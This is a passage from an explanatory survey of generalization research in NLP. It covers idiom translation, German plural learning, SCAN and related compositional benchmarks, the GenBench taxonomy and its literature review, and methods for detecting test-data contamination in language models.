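The same networks were thus not local enough on ordinary sentences and too local on idioms. Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, looked for the cause inside transformers that translate English into seven European languages. They used about 37,000 sentences containing 1,482 idioms. Some sentences used the idiom figuratively and others literally, as in "When I kicked the bucket, it fell over". The transformers translated between 76% and 82% of the figurative uses word for word, depending on the language.

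When a transformer did paraphrase an idiom, the idiom's words attended more to each other and less to the surrounding sentence in the encoder, as if the idiom were one long word. The decoder then drew less on the individual English nouns. Dankers and colleagues conclude that the encoder groups the idiom's words together, but often too weakly. They recommend caution with methods meant to make translation systems more compositional, and suggest checking how those methods affect idioms.

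Large language models translate idioms much better, but literal translation is still a common error. Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, found that the best of nine systems, GPT-4, made errors in 28% of cases. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), GPT-4.1 translated figurative expressions too literally in 43 of 100 examples. In *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), which tests whether models can match idioms across languages, literal translations were the most common wrong answers, though letting DeepSeek-V3.2 reason before answering reduced these errors.

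Automatic scoring can hide overly literal translation. According to *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (2026), most systems that estimate translation quality, especially older ones, rate literal translations of idioms above idiomatic ones. A developer who relied on these systems would reward excessive localism, much as the artificial tests do.

### German plurals

An idiom is an exception to a rule that covers nearly everything else. German plurals are harder to sort into rule and exception, because no ending covers a majority of nouns. *Generalising to German Plural Noun Classes* (Dankers, Langedijk and colleagues, 2021) uses dictionary data in which 45% of nouns take -n or -en, 26% take -e, 17% take no ending, 5% take -s and 4% take -er.

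Some researchers have argued that German speakers treat the rare plural ending -s as the default for unfamiliar words, and that a neural network would not because it follows frequency. *Inflecting when there's no majority* (2020) partly supports this argument. For odd-sounding invented words, a network preferred the most frequent ending, unlike the speakers.

Dankers and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the plural endings of 46,000 German nouns from only the letters of the singular and the grammatical gender. The networks got the ending right for 92.3% of new nouns, compared with 89.0% for a program that learns explicit rules. Early in training, they overgeneralized, putting common endings on nouns that take -s or -er. On invented words, they used -s surprisingly often. The first networks seemed to do so more for odd-sounding words, as speakers reportedly do, but this pattern was not statistically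 reliable in 95 further networks.

The invented words averaged only 4.6 letters. In the training data, nouns that take -s average 8 letters, compared with about 11 for nouns overall. To find out whether the networks were using length, Dankers and colleagues put another noun, such as "Haupt" ("main"), in front of each test noun. The last part of a German compound determines its plural, so the ending should stay the same, but the networks used -s less often. They had learned to associate short words with -s, a correlation in the training data that has no basis in German grammar.

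The networks had also learned two sensible cues, a noun's gender and its last letters, which the rule-learning program relies on too. Telling a network that a noun was feminine made it choose -n or -en most of the time. Diagnostic classifiers could read the chosen ending from the networks' hidden states, and Dankers and colleagues also tested whether the networks used that information. For nouns given a wrong ending, they adjusted the hidden state in the direction that the classifier associated with the right one. This corrected 43% of the errors on nouns that take -n or -en, 18–25% for three other classes, and only 9% for -s. The information therefore affects the output, though least for -s, the class where the networks relied on length.

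### Whether gains on SCAN carry over to translation

By 2021, many designs scored well on SCAN, but it was unclear whether they helped on other tasks. In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) modified a standard transformer to imitate a convolutional network. They added a learned gate that controls how much each attention layer contributes, and learned attention biases toward particular distances between words. They trained the standard and modified transformers on SCAN and on translation.

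| Test | Standard transformer | Modified transformer |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 3.4% | 43.0% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| German to English | 34.64 BLEU | 34.66 BLEU |
| Nepali to English | 7.94 BLEU | 8.40 BLEU |
| English to Nepali | 4.43 BLEU | 5.01 BLEU |
| English to French, new adjective–noun pairs | 64% | 73% |

The large gain on "jump" did not carry over to German–English translation, where training data is plentiful. There were small gains on Nepali, where data is scarce, although a BLEU score of 5 still indicates very poor translation.

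The French test is the closest to SCAN. Some French adjectives precede the noun and others follow it, so "good solution" is "bonne solution" but "permanent solution" is "solution permanente". Chaabouni and colleagues filtered a collection of European Parliament debates so that each of eight nouns occurred with only one adjective. "Solution", for example, occurred only with "permanent", while "good" occurred before many other nouns. They then tested the models on 659 sentences that required the other word order, and counted how often the translation contained both the right adjective and the right noun. In one sentence, the standard transformer translated "good solution" as "solution adéquate", which changes the adjective and keeps the familiar word order. The modified version produced "bonne solution".

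This suggests that "jump" measures something that matters in real language when a word has appeared in few contexts. But Chaabouni and colleagues had tried several changes to the transformer and continued with the only one that did not hurt German–English translation. Another variant, which could attend only to nearby words, scored 33.6% on SCAN's "jump" test, a tenfold gain over the standard transformer, but translated worse than the standard transformer in all four tests with Nepali and Sinhala.

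### Adjectives and nouns in language models

Language models have read so much text that withholding a combination from training is no longer feasible for most researchers. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, instead tested whether models draw the right inferences from phrases, and compared their answers with what their internal states encode. They used three tasks:

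- **AddOne** tests what an added adjective does to a sentence. If the runner set a new record, the runner set a record, but if police arrested an alleged thief, they may not have arrested a thief.
- **PLANE** tests whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- **CompComb** has 45 sets of words such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat". The model must recognize that a trenchcoat is closer to a coat than a turncoat is.

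Dhar and colleagues link these tasks to substitutivity, systematicity and overgeneralization, though AddOne adds a word instead of replacing one with a synonym. They tested twelve models with 2 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families. Larger models and models tuned to follow instructions were often no better. On AddOne, instruction tuning lowered the smaller Llama 2 model's score from 78 to 18. Yet simple classifiers could predict the correct answers from the models' internal states better than chance, usually most accurately from the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably represent composition but do not reliably use it.

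Some of these scores may come from models that gave the same answer to every item. On PLANE, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33, the score a constant answer would get if half of the correct answers were yes. On AddOne, three models scored exactly 78.49, which a constant answer would get if it were right for about 85% of the items. The fall from 78 to 18 may therefore mean that a model stopped giving the most common answer, rather than that it lost any ability.

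The evidence from internal states is also limited. PLANE has 60,000 training examples, enough for a classifier to itself learn part of the task. The German study altered the internal states to see whether the answers changed, but Dhar and colleagues did not, and they acknowledge that their results do not establish a causal link.

### Questions about a database

*CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) returned to a more controlled design. A model must translate an English question into a query for DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia. One question might be "Who is the spouse of Marian Robinson's child?" and another "Who is both Michelle Obama's spouse and Malia Obama's parent?" Together, they contain all the parts of a third question, "Who is both the spouse of Marian Robinson's child and Malia Obama's parent?"

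The largest questions combine nine facts. Schmidt and colleagues made three datasets that differ in how large the training questions are, and always tested on larger questions. This is partly a test of productivity, although they call it a test of systematicity. They scored each query by F1, which is 1 if it returns exactly the right results and 0 if it returns none of them.

| Dataset | Share of the full question's facts in the largest training questions | Finetuned GPT-4o-mini, training questions | Finetuned GPT-4o-mini, test questions | Best model when given the parts |
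|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Medium | 50% | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Hard | 25%, but at least two facts | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Without finetuning, no model scored above 0.09 on the test questions, even with examples in the prompt. This is weak evidence about composition, because the models also did badly on questions about a single fact. They often may not have known DBpedia's name for a relation.

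The last column is better evidence because each prompt contained up to ten smaller questions with their correct queries, which together covered every part of the new question. The best models still scored only 0.51 to 0.57. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the models are not systematic in a strict sense. But they tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, which was small even then, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

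### How well artificial tests predict behavior on natural data

Artificial tests have been fairly good at revealing kinds of error that also occur in natural language. In both PCFG SET and Dutch translation, networks overgeneralize before they learn exceptions, and a noun seen with only one adjective causes some of the same problems as "jump". The size of a failure in an artificial test is a much poorer guide to its size in natural language. Lake and Baroni's network correctly translated only one of eight sentences with the invented word "daxy", but the network in *Jump to better conclusions*, trained with different settings, got 70.8% right.

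Artificial tests are also a poor guide to which network is best. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, trained six kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets. SCAN and COGS are artificial, while people wrote the questions in GeoQuery and Spider, another dataset of database questions. For each pair of splits, they calculated how similarly the two rank the models, using Kendall's τ:

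τ = (pairs of models ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

Six models form 15 pairs, so if two tests rank 9 pairs in the same order and 6 in the opposite order, τ is 0.2. The average τ was 0.54 between two splits of human-written data, 0.22 between two artificial ones, and 0.19 between an artificial and a human-written one. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the threshold that Sun and colleagues set for high agreement. Repeating the same test with new random seeds gave an average τ of only 0.76, so some of the disagreement is noise.

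Using the same kind of test did not raise agreement much. Length splits, which all four datasets have, agreed with each other at only 0.16 on average. GeoQuery and Spider may have agreed more with each other just because both consist of database questions and Sun and colleagues split them in the same ways, rather than because humans wrote them.

Pretraining also complicates these tests, because a model may already know the words that researchers withhold from the training set. When Sun and colleagues replaced such words with meaningless strings, the scores of the pretrained models dropped sharply, while those of the models trained from scratch did not. Part of the pretrained models' apparent compositional generalization therefore came from familiarity with the words.

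## The GenBench taxonomy and its five axes, 2022–2023

The disagreement among compositional benchmarks was part of a larger confusion about the word "generalization". For decades, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had mostly tested generalization with random splits, and scores on those splits rose quickly. On GLUE, a popular collection of English tasks, they rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 less than a year later. Meanwhile, many studies found that models with excellent scores failed on other kinds of new data. Researchers presented all these studies as work on generalization, but a network that can't execute "jump twice", a classifier that works badly for speakers of one dialect and a translation system that mistranslates internet slang have quite different problems, and fixing one may do nothing for the others.

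Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, set out to create a common way to describe studies of generalization. The paper had twenty authors from many institutions, and Dieuwke Hupkes, by then at Meta's research lab FAIR, led the GenBench project. When the work appeared in a journal, the University of Amsterdam (2023) wrote that researchers defined generalization differently and had no common standards for evaluating it, so developers did not usually test new models for it systematically.

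The GenBench taxonomy describes an experiment along five axes: the researchers' motivation, the type of generalization, how the datasets differ, where that difference comes from, and which stages of training and testing it occurs between. The taxonomy doesn't test models itself. The team used it to classify several hundred published experiments. The journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2023.

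### Motivation

Researchers' motivation for testing generalization affects what they should count as success. A model that learns to classify sentences from English examples and then classifies Japanese ones does something a person who knows only English can't. This ability is useful in a product, but it isn't evidence that the model learns as people do.

Hupkes and colleagues distinguish four motivations. Practical studies investigate where a model can be used or how to improve it. In 2018, for example, Michel and Neubig examined how well translation systems trained on standard text translate noisy text from an internet platform. Cognitive studies compare models with people, or use models to form hypotheses about people, as in the work on German plurals.

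Intrinsic studies test whether a model has learned the intended task in the intended way. In 2019, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested them on other datasets for the same task. The models did poorly, which suggests that they had learned the peculiarities of their training data.

Fairness studies test whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. Dixon and colleagues found in 2018 that classifiers for toxic comments gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score, because the word "gay" was common in the toxic comments in their training data. This category also includes some research on efficiency, since a model that needs less data is more useful to speakers of languages with little written text.

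The four motivations overlap. A study of compositional generalization may be cognitive if the researchers want machines to generalize as people do, and practical if they want a method that raises benchmark scores. GenBench nevertheless records only one motivation per experiment, based on the reasons the researchers give.

### Type of generalization

The second axis has six values:

- Compositional generalization is what SCAN, PCFG SET and COGS test. Hupkes and colleagues define it as systematically recombining previously learned elements, so as to map new inputs made up of those elements to their correct outputs.
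- Structural generalization concerns grammatical form, whether or not the model interprets that form correctly. In 2021, Jumelet and colleagues removed certain grammatical environments from the training data of language models, then tested whether the models could handle those environments anyway. The German plurals belong here too.
- Cross-task generalization means handling tasks other than the ones in training. In 2022, Wei and colleagues finetuned a language model on prompts for one set of tasks and tested it on another set.
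- Cross-lingual generalization means carrying a skill from one language to another. In 2019, Pires and colleagues finetuned Multilingual BERT, a model pretrained on many languages, with English examples. It did well in languages with other scripts, but had systematic trouble when the word order differed, as between English and Japanese.
- Cross-domain generalization means coping with a new topic, style or time period. In 2018, Ryu and colleagues studied how a model that classifies product reviews as positive or negative handles reviews of newly released products.
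- Robustness means ignoring accidental patterns in the training data. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues studied datasets of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Models could often give the right answer from the second sentence alone, because a word like "not" made "contradiction" more likely.

Robustness can resemble cross-domain generalization, since both may involve a second dataset for the same task. In a cross-domain study, the researchers usually know how the two datasets differ. Robustness problems tend to come from unintended effects of data collection and can be hard to spot.

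### Why compositional generalization is hard to define for language models

The definition of compositional generalization requires an input and a separate output. In SCAN and COGS, the input is a linguistic form and the output represents its meaning, so a wrong output shows that the network mapped the form to the wrong meaning.

A language model learns to continue text, so its inputs and outputs are both strings of ordinary words. Suppose a model that has never seen "brown cat" continues "The brown cat" with "slept on the sofa". The continuation is sensible, but it doesn't give the meaning of "brown cat", and thousands of others would have been just as good. The model could also have produced it by ignoring "brown". The example therefore shows structural generalization at most.

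Hupkes and colleagues knew of few explicit attempts to test compositionality systematically in models trained only on text, and left open whether and how anyone could do so. The closest examples they mention are two studies from 2020. Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 could use an invented word correctly in a sentence, and Talmor and colleagues finetuned language models on questions that require combining several facts.

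A prompt can restore part of the distinction. If someone asks a chatbot to turn SCAN commands into actions, each input again has one correct output. But the definition also requires "previously learned elements" and "new inputs". To show that a model has recombined elements, researchers need to know that it has learned each element and has not already been trained on the combination. They can rarely check this when they don't know what was in the pretraining text.

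### Shift type

The third axis describes the difference between two datasets mathematically. Let x be an input, such as a review, and y its correct output, such as "negative". The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair of input and output, and it is always the product of two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

The first factor, p(x), is how common each input is. The second, p(y|x), is how likely each output is for a given input, and so describes the task. Each factor can change or stay the same between training and test, which gives four possibilities.

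Hupkes and colleagues illustrate a change in the second factor with the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. In a made-up example, a model trains on software reviews, 10% of which read "It doesn't run". All of those are negative, and the answers for all other reviews stay the same.

| Test data | Share of reviews that read "It doesn't run" | Share of those that are negative | Type of shift |
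|---|---|---|---|
| More reviews of the same software | 10% | 100% | none (i.i.d.) |
| Reviews of software that crashes more | 40% | 100% | covariate shift |
| Mascara reviews, phrase equally common | 10% | 0% | label shift |
| Mascara reviews, phrase more common | 40% | 0% | full shift |

In a covariate shift, only the input distribution p(x) changes. The COGS test set is an example, because its sentences are new but the rules for translating them are the same as in the training set. A model that has learned the task from the training data should handle this kind of shift, so a failure suggests that it hasn't learned the task.

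In a label shift, only p(y|x) changes. Other researchers often call this concept shift, and many use "label shift" for a change in how common each label is. Hupkes and colleagues list several causes besides a change of domain: annotators may disagree, usage may change over time, or the task may change, as when the same sentence is labeled "negative" for sentiment and "positive" for toxicity. The set of possible labels can also change. In 2019, for example, Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT mainly to fill in missing words, then added new parameters so it could learn entirely different labels during finetuning.

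A full shift changes both factors. For example, in 2020 Papadimitriou and Jurafsky tested whether pretraining a network on music affects how it learns language afterwards. The old and new labels in a full shift don't have to contradict each other, because the new inputs may never have occurred in the old data.

Two further values cover studies that fit none of these. One, "multiple shifts", is for experiments that examine more than one change at once. In 2022, for instance, Li and colleagues compared how different pretrained models handle an out-of-distribution split during finetuning, so the data changed both between pretraining and finetuning and between finetuning and testing.

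"Assumed shift" is for studies whose authors assume that the test data differ from the training data but neither check this nor rely on earlier research that did. One example is BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks that Srivastava and colleagues published in 2022. Several of the tasks are meant to measure generalization, but the training data of the models the researchers tested are not public. The label therefore describes what researchers know about the data, which may have a covariate shift, a full shift or no shift. On its website, GenBench says it hopes the label will be temporary.

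### Why a label shift has no right answer

A model trained on software reviews would reasonably label "It doesn't run" as negative. In a mascara review the same phrase is praise, so a test set of mascara reviews would count that label as wrong. To give the expected label, the model would have to contradict what it learned about the phrase in training, so it is unclear which answer would be good generalization.

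Hupkes and colleagues describe two ways to handle this label shift: train the model further on the new labels, or add the missing information to the input. "Software: it doesn't run" and "Mascara: it doesn't run" are different inputs, so they can have different labels without contradiction. The label shift then becomes a covariate shift, or disappears if both kinds of review occur in training and test. Prompts can distinguish tasks in the same way, so the same sentence can require different answers after "Is this review positive?" and "Is this comment toxic?"

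The overgeneralization test on PCFG SET is close to a label shift, so a higher score on it was not clearly better. The input did not indicate whether the experimenters wanted the network to apply the rule or the exception.

### Shift source

The fourth axis is about where the difference between the datasets comes from. Hupkes and colleagues start with a base distribution, p(x, y, τ), which covers all the data in an experiment. The Greek letter τ (tau) stands for some property of each item, such as its length or date. A rule f then looks at τ and decides whether the item may go into a particular dataset:

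training data: p(x, y | f_train(τ) = true)

test data: p(x, y | f_test(τ) = true)

In SCAN's length split, the property τ is the number of actions in the output, f_train is true for up to 22 actions, and f_test is true for 24 or more. In CFQ's maximum-divergence splits, τ can't be calculated from a single question because it depends on which other questions are already in each set. τ can also depend on the model, for example on how quickly it learned an item.

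It follows from these formulas that the choice of τ limits which type of shift can occur:

- If τ is a random number unrelated to x and y, selecting items by τ changes neither factor. This is an ordinary random split.
- If τ depends only on the input, as with "contains the phrase 'brown cat'", then anyone who knows x also knows τ. Selecting by τ can't change p(y|x), so it can produce only a covariate shift. SCAN's length split also belongs here, because each command has exactly one correct output.
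- If τ is something that the input doesn't reveal, such as the product under review or the year of writing, p(y|x) may change as well.

The values of this axis differ in how much the experimenters control. With naturally occurring shifts, they control neither the data nor the rule for splitting it. In 2021, for example, Lazaridou and colleagues tested language models on texts from different time periods. With partitioned natural data, the experimenters use natural text but choose how to split it. In 2020, for example, Raunak and colleagues split translation data so that longer sentences were in the test set.

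In a generated shift, one dataset is natural and researchers construct the other for the experiment. HANS (McCoy et al., 2019) tests models trained on natural sentence pairs. It includes constructed pairs that share most of their words but whose second sentence doesn't follow from the first, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". A model that relies on shared words gets these pairs wrong. The fourth value, fully generated data, covers SCAN, PCFG SET, COGS and CFQ. The English sentences in COGS and CFQ also come from programs.

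More control over the data makes a failure easier to interpret, but generated data may not resemble the data a model receives in use. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that models rank differently on artificial and human-written tests.

### Shift locus

The fifth axis records between which stages the data change. A modern language model typically goes through three stages, which Hupkes and colleagues write as probability distributions. In simplified form:

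pretraining: p(θ̂ | pretraining data, settings, θ₀)

training or finetuning: p(θ* | training data, settings, θ̂)

testing: p(test outputs | test inputs, θ*)

Here θ₀ stands for the network's starting weights, θ̂ for its weights after pretraining, and θ* for its final weights. The first two lines are distributions because the same data and settings can lead to different weights, which is why COGS scores varied with the random seed. If researchers train a network from scratch, there are no pretraining data. If they only prompt a pretrained model, there are no training data in the second line, so θ* is the same as θ̂.

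The axis has five values:

- Train–test is the classic setup, with no separate pretraining. Mul and Zuidema's logic experiments are an example.
- Finetune train–test applies when a pretrained model is finetuned on one distribution and tested on another. Fu and Liu's tests of Llama and Qwen on SCAN fit here.
- Pretrain–train applies when the shift comes before finetuning and the final test is i.i.d. In 2016, Freitag and Al-Onaizan studied how well an existing translation system adapts to new domains.
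- Pretrain–test applies when researchers test a pretrained model directly, usually by prompting, as with BIG-bench.
- Multiple loci applies when an experiment examines shifts both before and after finetuning. In 2020, Tu and colleagues studied how robust various pretrained models are to spurious correlations after finetuning.

The locus affects what researchers can conclude about each stage. If a finetuned model fails on an o.o.d. test, either the pretraining or the finetuning may be at fault, and an experiment that varies only one of them can't separate the two. The conclusions also depend on whether researchers evaluate one trained model or the procedure that produced it. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues examined a language model that others had already trained, which can reveal a lot about that model. Mul and Zuidema trained several kinds of network, which gives more evidence about how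 each design learns.

Some cases are still unclear under these definitions. For example, when researchers evaluate a language model on new text, the test is next-word prediction, which is also the pretraining task. GenBench classifies this as train–test because the task hasn't changed.

### Two evaluation cards

To encourage researchers to report all this, Hupkes and colleagues designed the evaluation card, a small grid that lists the values of all five axes. Researchers mark where each experiment belongs with a different symbol and include the card in their paper. It resembles the model cards that some developers publish with their models. A tool on the GenBench website generates the cards.

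The table below shows a completed card for each of two experiments. The first is the systematicity test on PCFG SET, in which four pairs of functions never occurred in training. The second is from *The ICL Consistency Test*, in which Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) prompted four sizes of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, and four of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. In in-context learning (ICL), a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights.

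| Axis | PCFG SET, systematicity | Language models tested by prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | intrinsic | practical |
| Type | compositional | robustness and cross-task |
| Shift type | covariate | assumed |
| Shift source | fully generated | generated shift |
| Shift locus | train–test | pretrain–test |

Most of the PCFG SET entries follow from the design. The property τ is whether a sequence contains one of the four pairs, f_train is true if it contains none, and f_test is true if it contains at least one. The functions mean the same in both sets, so only p(x) changes. The motivation is more debatable. The experimenters wanted to know what kind of solution the networks had learned, which makes the study intrinsic, but it could also be classified as cognitive because the tests draw on theories of human language.

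Weber and colleagues say they test robustness and cross-task generalization under an assumed shift from pretraining to test data. Their motivation seems best classified as "practical" because they stress that unpredictable answers cause problems in real applications. The source of the shift fits "generated shift" because the pretraining data are mostly natural text, while the prompts combine existing sentence pairs with instructions and examples chosen for the experiment.

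The models had to decide how two sentences are related. Weber and colleagues varied the prompt in ways that should not affect the answer, such as the wording of the instruction, the number of solved examples (two or five) and whether those examples all had the same label. This gave 96 versions of the prompt, which they combined with 600 sentence pairs from each of two datasets. They measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

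κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two versions of a prompt get the same answer on 70% of items, and would do so on a third by chance, κ is about 0.55. In the trial on one of the two datasets, no variation had a κ above 0.75 for any model. The accuracy of the large models ranged from below chance to 67%, depending on the prompt.

Both datasets are public, so the models may have seen some of the sentence pairs in pretraining. Weber and colleagues assume that only a negligible part of the pretraining data looked like their prompts, but they could not check, hence the word "assumed" on the card. This limits how far one can take the results. It would have been a serious weakness if the models had been perfectly consistent, because memorized answers are consistent too. But the models were inconsistent, and a model that changes its answer when only the wording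 of the instruction changes is not robust, whatever it was trained on. Some of the variations are less convincing. One takes the solved examples from a different task, which could reasonably confuse a person as well.

On PCFG SET, by contrast, anyone can check that the training data leave out the four pairs, so a correct answer is also evidence of generalization. But the card gives no reason to think a network that scores well would be useful for anything else.

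### What the cards leave out

Hupkes and colleagues chose coarse categories to draw conclusions about the whole field. As a result, very different experiments can have identical cards. For example, the productivity and systematicity tests on PCFG SET have the same five values, since both are compositional, covariate, fully generated and train–test. But the tests measure different abilities, and the networks did much worse on productivity. The card therefore supplements a description of the experiment and can't replace it.

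The taxonomy also doesn't measure how large a shift is. A CFQ split with a compound divergence of 0.2 gets the same card as one with 0.7, although the second is much harder. Hupkes and colleagues would like a later version to capture this difficulty, but they warn that the difference between two distributions is often hard to quantify.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examines one kind of shift, the passage of time. In three large collections of web text for pretraining, grammar, topics and meaning drifted further from their starting point over time. Models did gradually worse as the time between their training and test data increased, and their performance fell more when they trained on older text and were tested on newer text than the other way around. A GenBench card would not record the size or direction of this time gap.

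Many labels also depend on judgment, because nobody can measure p(x) for all English text and any two real datasets differ at least slightly. GenBench acknowledges that there is probably always a covariate shift between pretraining and finetuning, but marks one only where the difference is of interest, because a label that fits every study would be useless. For example, GenBench ignores the fact that BERT's pretraining inputs contain a special symbol in place of missing words and its finetuning inputs don't, although this is strictly a covariate shift.

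Changes of domain are harder to classify. Hupkes and colleagues usually count them as covariate shifts if the task stays the same, but their example of software and mascara reviews shows that a change of domain can also change the correct labels.

The three-stage picture of training was already becoming too simple in 2022, when some studies used more stages. Alpaca is a small-scale example of the problem, because it was instruction-tuned between pretraining and testing, and the entry "pretrain–test" omits that step. Fu and Liu's models had supervised finetuning and then reinforcement learning. Hupkes and colleagues say the taxonomy can accommodate any number of stages, but the standard card would need more boxes.

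They also left out studies with more than one modality, such as text with images, because these involve more distributions and therefore more possible shifts. In robotics there can be many more. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) starts from a base task such as "put carrot on plate" and distinguishes the ways a new situation can differ from it. The researchers tested robots on 13 such axes in more than 1,600 trials. Larger datasets from many kinds of robot helped on several axes but did little on those where the robots struggled most, a pattern that GenBench's six types would not have revealed.

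Finally, the team reviewed only studies of behavior, leaving out work that examines a network's internal states, such as the diagnostic classifiers for arithmetic. Hupkes and colleagues see no reason in principle why the taxonomy could not cover such work, and think it would be worthwhile to compare behavioral and internal studies that have the same values on its axes. The omission is significant for systematicity because the original dispute was about representations.

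Hupkes and colleagues themselves raise a more basic objection, that generalization may not matter much for the largest models. If a model has trained on an enormous amount of English, nearly everything English speakers ask of it may resemble something in its training data, which would make ordinary use close to an i.i.d. test. They don't take a position, but ask researchers who believe this about their own system to say so and explain why. Explaining this would be difficult for most commercial models, because it requires comparing how people use a model with training data that outsiders can't see.

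## What the GenBench review found and what followed, 2022–2026

Hupkes and colleagues used the GenBench taxonomy to map which kinds of generalization researchers had tested and which they had neglected. They searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics papers, for titles and abstracts containing "generalization", "generalize" or the British spellings. They removed papers that tested only on random splits and papers that used the word in another sense, as in "a generalization of a method".

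One member of the team labeled each remaining paper on the five axes, and a second checked the labels. If they could not agree, a third joined them. A paper with several kinds of experiment got a separate entry for each. Many of the labels depend on judgment, so it would be useful to know how often two people would have chosen the same ones independently. The procedure could catch mistakes, but it doesn't show this rate of agreement because the second person started from the first one's labels.

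The preprint covers 449 papers and 619 experiments, while the journal version, published in October 2023, covers more than 700 experiments. The percentages below come from the preprint and may differ somewhat from those in the journal version.

The search also missed some well-known work published outside the Anthology. The statistics exclude the original papers on SCAN, CFQ and PCFG SET, which appeared in machine learning and AI venues, although the taxonomy uses all three as examples. They also exclude many papers in which companies introduce new language models.

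### What researchers had tested

| Axis | Largest group | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | practical, by a wide margin | fairness accounts for 3% |
| Type | cross-domain, over 30% | robustness, cross-task and compositional follow; structural and cross-lingual are rarest |
| Shift type | covariate, the vast majority | assumed shifts are fairly common and increasing |
| Shift source | naturally occurring, almost half | fully generated data accounts for 11% |
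| Shift locus | train–test and finetune train–test, together the majority | pretrain–test and multiple loci are rarest but increasing |

Three percent of 619 experiments is only about 19. Hupkes and colleagues warn that their keywords may have missed fairness studies, and that researchers who work across languages often write "transfer" instead of "generalization". But they also suspect that cross-lingual studies are rare because the field concentrates on English.

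Most researchers examined only one stage of training. Cross-task generalization was the only type that they often tested across a shift from pretraining to a later stage. The review found no studies that tested compositional generalization across the shift from pretraining to finetuning, which is consistent with how hard this ability is to define for models that learn from plain text.

### Practical aims and artificial data

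Compositional studies rely mainly on fully generated data, which is rare in research on robustness or on generalization across tasks and languages. Yet the most common motivation for these studies is practical. Hupkes and colleagues see a mismatch, because they know of little evidence that more compositional models do better on natural language tasks.

The GenBench review identifies a similar problem among practical studies in general, over 20% of which use either fully generated data or natural data with an artificial split. That figure combines two different cases. A developer who trains a translation system on short sentences and tests it on long ones is using real text, and learns how the system handles a situation that may well come up in use. SCAN consists entirely of generated data, so a score on it is much weaker evidence of how any product will perform.

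Hupkes and colleagues called for more studies that compare results across kinds of data, such as Chaabouni and colleagues' test of whether gains on SCAN carry over to translation. Sun and colleagues later found low agreement between artificial and human-written tests, which suggests that the mismatch is a real problem.

### Why assumed shifts became the central difficulty

Assumed shifts occurred mostly in studies that tested a pretrained model without finetuning it. When researchers finetune a model, they can compare their own training and test sets even if they know little about the pretraining data. When they only prompt it, the only possible shift is between the pretraining data and the test data. Developers often keep pretraining data private, and even public collections are so large that they are hard to analyze. Hupkes and colleagues called the rise in assumed shifts a movement "in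 the wrong direction".

The true share is probably higher than in the review, because the Anthology omits many papers that introduce large models. The practice has also become harder to avoid now that people mostly use language models by prompting them.

If a prompted model answers a test question correctly, it may have generalized, or it may have trained on that question, a problem called test-data contamination. Researchers who have the training data can search them for the test questions. Yanai Elazar, another GenBench author, led the development of What's In My Big Data, a tool that searches several public collections of training text. But a search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations. A match also doesn't prove that the model memorized the answer, because the text may contain the question without the answer.

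Without access to the training data, researchers have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behavior. Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford spoke about building such tests at the first GenBench workshop (GenBench, 2023). One test from his group checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in random orders. The published order is usually arbitrary, so if it is compared with 99 random orders, a model that has never seen the file has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking it first. A negative result is less informative, because the model may have trained on the same questions in a different order.

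Another problem is that the combinations a compositional test withholds may appear elsewhere in the training data, even if none of the test's questions do. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. Researchers can remove "brown cat" from a finetuning set, for example, but not from all of the model's pretraining text. Xu and colleagues argue that leakage grows with the amount of pretraining text, which is plausible, but they do not measure it.

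Hupkes and colleagues suggested learning from experiments on people, since psychologists can't control what an adult has heard either. Psychologists often use invented words, which a participant has almost certainly never conjugated before. This is less certain for a language model, because its training data may include descriptions of the experiment. Researchers can sometimes inspect that data, though, whereas they have no full record of what a person has heard.

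In another talk at the 2023 workshop, Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen went further. She argued that nobody had established that large language models had the "emergent properties" many people claimed for them, if the term means generalizing beyond the training data, and that researchers did not yet have the methods to establish this.

### The 2023 workshop and its benchmarking task

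Besides the taxonomy, Hupkes and colleagues wanted a shared platform for important generalization tests, with a leaderboard. They wanted a broad community to run the platform instead of a single group, and they organized two workshops at EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, partly to build it.

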